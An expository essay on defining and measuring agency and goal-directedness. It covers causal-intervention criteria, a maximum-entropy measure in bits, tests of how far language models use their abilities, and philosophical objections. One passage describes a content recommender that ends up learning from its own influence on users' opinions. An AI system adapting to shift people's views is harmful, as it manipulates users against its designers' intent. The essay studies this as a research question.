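1. List the variables and their mechanisms, with a way to measure and set each one.
2. Hold everything fixed except two variables, change one of them, and draw an arrow if the other changes.
3. Where one mechanism affects another, repeat the experiment after cutting the links to later events.
4. Mark a variable as a decision if its policy responds to a later result for that result's own sake, and mark that result as the system's utility.

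The third step separates ends from means. If getting the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse goes, the mouse has no reason to care how slippery the ice is, so its position was only a means to the cheese. Nothing in the graph comes after the cheese, so the mouse's interest in it cannot depend on a further result.

Kenton and colleagues proved that the procedure finds the correct graph if the experimenter can make any change to the mechanisms and the system always finds the best policy and breaks ties in the same way. These are strong assumptions. Assuming that the system finds the best policy excludes an explanation that Armstrong and Mindermann left open, in which the mover wants darkness and always chooses the worst way of getting it. Such a mover would also learn to reach the lamp again after someone crossed its wires.

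### Crossed wires, with and without relearning

Consider two movers that have always reached the lamp. The first has a fixed rule: if the lamp is on the left, signal left, and if it is on the right, signal right. The second starts with the same rule but revises it after failures. Someone then crosses the wires in both:

| | Before the change | Just after it | Much later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Reaches the lamp | Goes the wrong way | Goes the wrong way |
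| Relearning | Reaches the lamp | Goes the wrong way | Reaches the lamp |

Only the second mover meets the criterion, but the two behave identically until the second has had time to learn, so an experimenter who uncrossed the wires after one trial would miss the difference. Kenton and colleagues require the change to last over many trials and count only the policy that the system finally settles on, so in practice somebody has to decide when the learning has finished.

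A further experiment could show what the second mover's goal is. Suppose the lamp also charges the mover's battery. The experimenter disconnects the charging circuit, gives the mover time to discover this, and crosses the wires again. If the mover no longer relearns its steering, its goal was the charge. If it relearns as before, its goal seems to be the light itself, or at least something other than the charge.

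The fixed mover has the same limitation as a thermostat. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, making the room colder. The thermostat is therefore not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition, although it passes Powers's test because it opposes disturbances to the temperature. Powers's subjects met both criteria, since they learned to cope when he reversed the link between the handle and the bar on the screen.

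But the thermostat's designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They say the same about reinforcement learning, in which a program repeatedly adjusts a policy to earn more reward. The training process would produce a different policy if actions had different effects, so it is part of an agent, but the finished policy alone usually is not an agent. They conclude that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. This is a more precise version of the suspicion in 1950 that people put the goals into machines, and it extends that idea to automatic training processes.

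The criterion can also reveal an influence that nobody intended. Some researchers had proposed that an online content recommender should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's actual opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers often build such a model from records of past clicks. If people's opinions began to respond differently to recommendations, the records would change, which would change the model and then what the system learned to recommend. The system would be adapting to its own influence on people's opinions, which its designers had tried to prevent.

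### Measuring goal-directedness in bits

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) wanted to measure how goal-directed a system is, not just whether it is. They also objected that a causal diagram of the same mouse can include or omit mechanism variables, and that Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent only if the diagram includes them. They returned to Dennett's idea that ascribing a goal is justified if it helps to predict behaviour. They define a system as goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that assuming it pursues that function predicts its choices well.

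A goal alone does not predict how often a system will make mistakes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success the system could achieve, and for each level they take the policy that reaches it while being as random as possible otherwise. These are called maximum entropy policies, because entropy measures randomness. When there is only one choice *d* in a situation *s*, they have the form

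π_β(*d* | *s*) = exp(β E[*U* | *d*, *s*]) / Σ exp(β E[*U* | *d*′, *s*]),

where E[*U* | *d*, *s*] is the expected utility of *d* and the sum is over all the options *d*′. If β is zero, the policy chooses at random. As β rises, it picks the best option more reliably, and if β is negative, it favours the worst. For a choice among *n* options, the maximum entropy goal-directedness of the observed policy π is

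MEG = max_β E_π[log π_β(*D* | *S*) − log(1/*n*)].

This is how much better the best-fitting model of a system pursuing the goal predicts the actual choices than random guessing does. If the system makes several choices, the total is the sum of their contributions. Using base-2 logarithms gives the answer in bits.

Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a mouse that can tell which side it is on goes there with probability *p*. The best-fitting pursuer also has probability *p* of going there, so the score is

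1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

| Probability of choosing the cheese side | Score in bits | Score in natural units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 |

MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms and work out the values 0.19 and 0.69. The other values follow from the same formula. The mouse in the last row, which never goes to the cheese, scores as high as one that always does because it is just as predictable. The score measures how unlikely the mouse's record with the cheese is to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who prefers a negative score for avoidance can add a minus sign when the mouse does worse than chance.

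Doubling all the utilities does not change the measure's score. A system scores zero if it chooses at random or cannot affect the result in question. The maximum score depends on the size of the task, so a mouse that made ten such choices perfectly could score 10 bits. Those ten choices would provide more evidence of a goal than one, but they would not mean that the mouse wanted the cheese ten times as much.

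They also proved that if a system affects a later result only through an earlier one, its score for the earlier result is at least as high as its score for the later one. If the mouse can relieve its hunger only by getting the cheese, it scores at least as well for getting cheese as for relieving hunger. A mouse that cares only about relieving its hunger could therefore score highly for getting cheese.

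MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated world of 40 squares, in which a system has to cross to the far corner without falling off a cliff while the wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. The best policy scored 37.8 natural units when a single square counted as the goal. When three or four squares counted, the scores were 16.8 and 18.9, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that the system did not get there by chance. But when the researchers searched for the utility function that best fitted the behaviour, the scores stayed between 32 and 36. The policies headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the official one predicted their behaviour better.

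The score also doesn't show whether a mover relearns. The lamp-seeker with a fixed rule scores 1 bit before someone crosses its wires, because it always reaches the lamp, and 1 bit afterwards, because it always misses. With the minus sign, its score falls from 1 to −1 and stays there, while the relearning mover's score eventually returns to 1. MacDermott and colleagues suggest computing the measure in deliberately altered worlds, which would combine their approach with Kenton and colleagues'.

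### Language models that stop measuring

A system may fail because it is not trying or because it lacks the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations in systems that produce text and can act by writing commands. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use the abilities one has to achieve a given goal:

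GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result given its abilities − random result).

In one task, a model had to choose two blocks from a set to build the tallest tower it could. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model could measure each one as often as it liked, but a reading was typically off by about 10 per cent. Averaging four readings would halve that error. With four blocks to choose from, two picked at random have an average total height of 15 centimetres, and the tallest two average 17. If a model's measuring ability should get it to 16.8 but it gets only 16.2, it has gained 1.2 centimetres over a random choice when it should have gained 1.8, so its score is 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67.

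To estimate how well a model should perform given its abilities, Everitt and colleagues first asked it only to estimate a block's height, then simulated 10,000 attempts with errors of the same size. In a second task, they gave the model the heights and asked for two towers as equal in height as possible. In a third, the model also had to build the towers while one action in five failed at random and excerpts from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. In the fourth, it faced all these demands together. In March and April 2025, they tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with three, four or five blocks, running each arrangement 30 times.

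Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task, and the length of the conversation did not explain the decline. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once and built a poor tower. The models kept roughly the same order across the four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects the model and not just the task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers somewhat, but they stayed well below what its abilities allowed.

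The test measures only how far these models pursued the goal in their instructions, so it doesn't show that they were lazy. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained them to keep their answers short, in which case a model that stopped measuring early could have been pursuing brevity efficiently. An experimenter could check this by letting the model take extra measurements without writing more text and seeing whether it then took more of them.

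*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports a more recent test that comes closer to the adaptation criterion. The researchers asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to reach a goal on grids of 49 to 225 squares. Rotating a grid, reflecting it or swapping the start with the goal did not significantly change the model's performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model picked up the key in only 17 per cent of runs.

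So the model's behaviour towards the key depended largely, but not entirely, on what the key could achieve. In the grids without a door, 75 per cent of its wasted moves went towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, it picked up the key 67 per cent of the time. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from games that keys bring progress.

The researchers also trained a second, smaller network to reconstruct the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity. It identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly and usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position, but was worse at finding walls. On average, 58 per cent of the model's moves that were wrong in the real grid were right in the reconstructed one, so some mistakes may have come from a poor internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

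That interpretation is plausible but unproven, because the researchers could read a map in the model but had not shown that the model used it to choose its moves. Overall, the moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one, at about 87 per cent against 82.5 per cent. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity, its choices changed only if they altered every layer at once.

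### Cheese, black holes and bluffing mice

Rajcic and Søgaard test MacDermott and colleagues' measure with awkward cases. If there is no cheese, they argue, no route is better than any other, so the measure cannot distinguish looking for cheese from wandering at random. They make the same argument about a stone that "wants" cheese but cannot move, and about a mouse beside a black hole that will swallow it whichever way it goes.

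The score is zero in all three cases, and Rajcic and Søgaard partly concede that this deals with the stone. MacDermott and colleagues say that the score measures the evidence that the chosen variables provide. An empty cage provides none, so a score of zero there doesn't mean that the mouse wants no cheese. If cheese is present in half the trials and the mouse always finds it in those trials, the average score is half a bit, whatever the mouse does in the others.

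Their objection that an observer can always describe a goal more finely is harder to answer. An experimenter could test whether a tennis player wants just to win or to win by a wide margin by offering a choice between a guaranteed narrow win and a likely large one. But nobody can test every such refinement, and the simulation with the cliff illustrates the danger, since the best-fitting goal was narrower than the one the researchers had used to compute the policy.

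Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine two mice competing for one piece of cheese. If one mouse walks away, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and each mouse's choice depends on the other's. The simplest causal graphs do not allow such loops. Kenton and colleagues' graphs let each mouse's policy depend on the other's, but calculating what the mice should do becomes much harder as the number of possible moves grows. The objection therefore limits where researchers can use these methods, but it does not show that the mice have no goals.

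Looking inside a system may not reveal its goal either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained other networks to identify the task from the first networks' connection strengths. These other networks did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that such a search fails because systems can pursue the same goal in too many different internal ways. The result is good evidence against reading goals directly from connection strengths, but weaker evidence against studying a network's activity while it works, which is how the other researchers recovered a rough map from GPT-OSS-20B. However, representing a goal's location on a map does not amount to a desire to reach it.

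### Is agency relative?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that measuring a system's agency requires first choosing a "reference frame". They start from an account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to that goal, and they hold that each of these properties depends on a further choice. The physicist Niels Bohr gave an example of how the boundary can vary, noting that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. An observer also needs some principle for ignoring trivial goals, because a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees can count as having that goal, and a rock can count as having the goal of rolling downhill.

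Their argument about adaptation bears on Kenton and colleagues' criterion. A fixed rule that turns left for one signal and right for another adapts in the sense that it responds to the signal, but the rule itself never changes. Nobody retrained the language models during the tests described above, so their internal rules also stayed fixed. Yet if someone writes in the instructions that left and right are now reversed, a capable model may steer correctly at once. The model has adapted its policy if the instructions count as information about how the world works, but has only followed its old policy if they count as just another input.

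Kenton and colleagues accept this kind of relativity, saying that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on the variables in the graph. If the observer leaves out a system's ultimate goal, the procedure will label the nearest means to it as the goal. They also describe a learning program in which one part chooses actions and another predicts their rewards. The program contains two agents in a detailed graph but is a single agent in a coarser one, and they consider both graphs accurate.

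Abel and colleagues go further when they call these choices arbitrary. They describe their argument as purely philosophical, with no formal proof, and leave open how an observer should choose a frame. But some frames can still be better than others. Two people may disagree about whether a thermostat's designer is part of the system and still agree on what the thermostat will do with a cooler attached. A frame that left out the cooler would predict this badly. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, defends goal-directedness measures in a similar way. He argues that they make the observer's interpretation explicit by specifying the candidate goals, and he accepts that a high score does not show that any of those goals is the system's own.

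*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* objects that agency could not be an objective feature of a system if it depended on the observer's frame. It proposes to look at how a system processes information. Class I systems respond to the present input and have no memory. Class II systems have a memory but combine it with new inputs by a fixed rule. In Class III systems, the rule itself changes as a result of what the system has done:

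*R*ₜ = *T*ₜ[*I*ₜ] + noise, and *T*ₜ₊₁ = *G*(*T*ₜ, *R*ₜ).

Here *I* is the input, *R* the output, *T* the rule that turns input into output, and *G* the way the rule changes. Under the proposal, Class III processing is necessary but not sufficient for agency. The proposal's example is an electrical component that does such processing by gradually adjusting its sensitivity, though hardly anyone would call it an agent.

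The proposal would distinguish the two lamp-seekers, since only the relearning one changes its rule. But a system's class still depends on how an observer describes it. If the observer treats the current rule *T* as part of the system's memory, then *G* is a fixed rule for updating that memory, and the Class III system becomes a Class II system. The paper lists on/off thermostats under both Class I and Class II. Ackoff's electronic rat raised much the same difficulty.

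### Ackoff and Emery's criteria compared

Ackoff and Emery judged whether a system chooses its means by whether it does different things under the *same* conditions. An ideal agent, as Kenton and colleagues define it, shows no such variety. It has one best policy and breaks ties the same way every time, so the position of the lamp is sufficient for its action, and in Ackoff's terms it only reacts. Its flexibility lies in adopting another policy when conditions change. In the maximum entropy measure, variety lowers a system's score unless the goal makes the options equally good. The woman who takes the train on seven mornings out of ten scores only 0.12 bits for wanting to be on time.

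That low score may be misleading, since she may want to be on time on seven mornings and to see the sea on the other three. If the observer also records what she wants each morning and she always takes the vehicle that suits it better, she scores 1 bit or close to it. MacDermott and colleagues make the same point about systems that follow instructions, whose goal-directedness can be fully measured only if the instruction is included. But their measure takes her changing wishes as given. Neither it nor the adaptation criterion requires a system to choose its own ends, as Ackoff and Emery's definition of a purposeful system did.

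All these theories leave important decisions to the observer. In Ackoff's theory, the observer selects the properties that make up the system's state. In the newer ones, the observer selects the variables and, where there are several candidates, the possible goals. The newer papers improve on Ackoff by stating these choices in a form that others can copy and change.

They also require different evidence. Ackoff's classes require repeated trials under constant conditions, while Ackoff and Emery's measures require estimates of how often a person makes each choice. Kenton and colleagues require an experimenter who can change what actions bring about and wait for the system to learn. The maximum entropy measure requires a record of choices and a way to find out what other choices would have achieved, so past observations alone are not enough.

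As a result, the theories classify several systems differently:

| System | Ackoff | Kenton and colleagues | MacDermott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp-seeker with a fixed rule | State-maintaining | Not an agent by itself | 1 bit for reaching the lamp |
| Lamp-seeker that relearns | Goal-seeking | Agent | 1 bit for reaching the lamp |
| Electronic rat without a memory | Goal-seeking | Not an agent by itself | Depends on the maze |
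| Garden machine that picks its task at random | Purposeful | The pick is not an agent's decision | 0 bits for the pick, if both tasks are equally likely |

The disagreement is sharpest over the garden machine, which Ackoff ranked with human beings. If every slug left the garden for good, the random controller would still send out the slug robot half the time, however long the robot searched without finding any. A gardener who had been choosing between collecting slugs and weeding would soon only weed.
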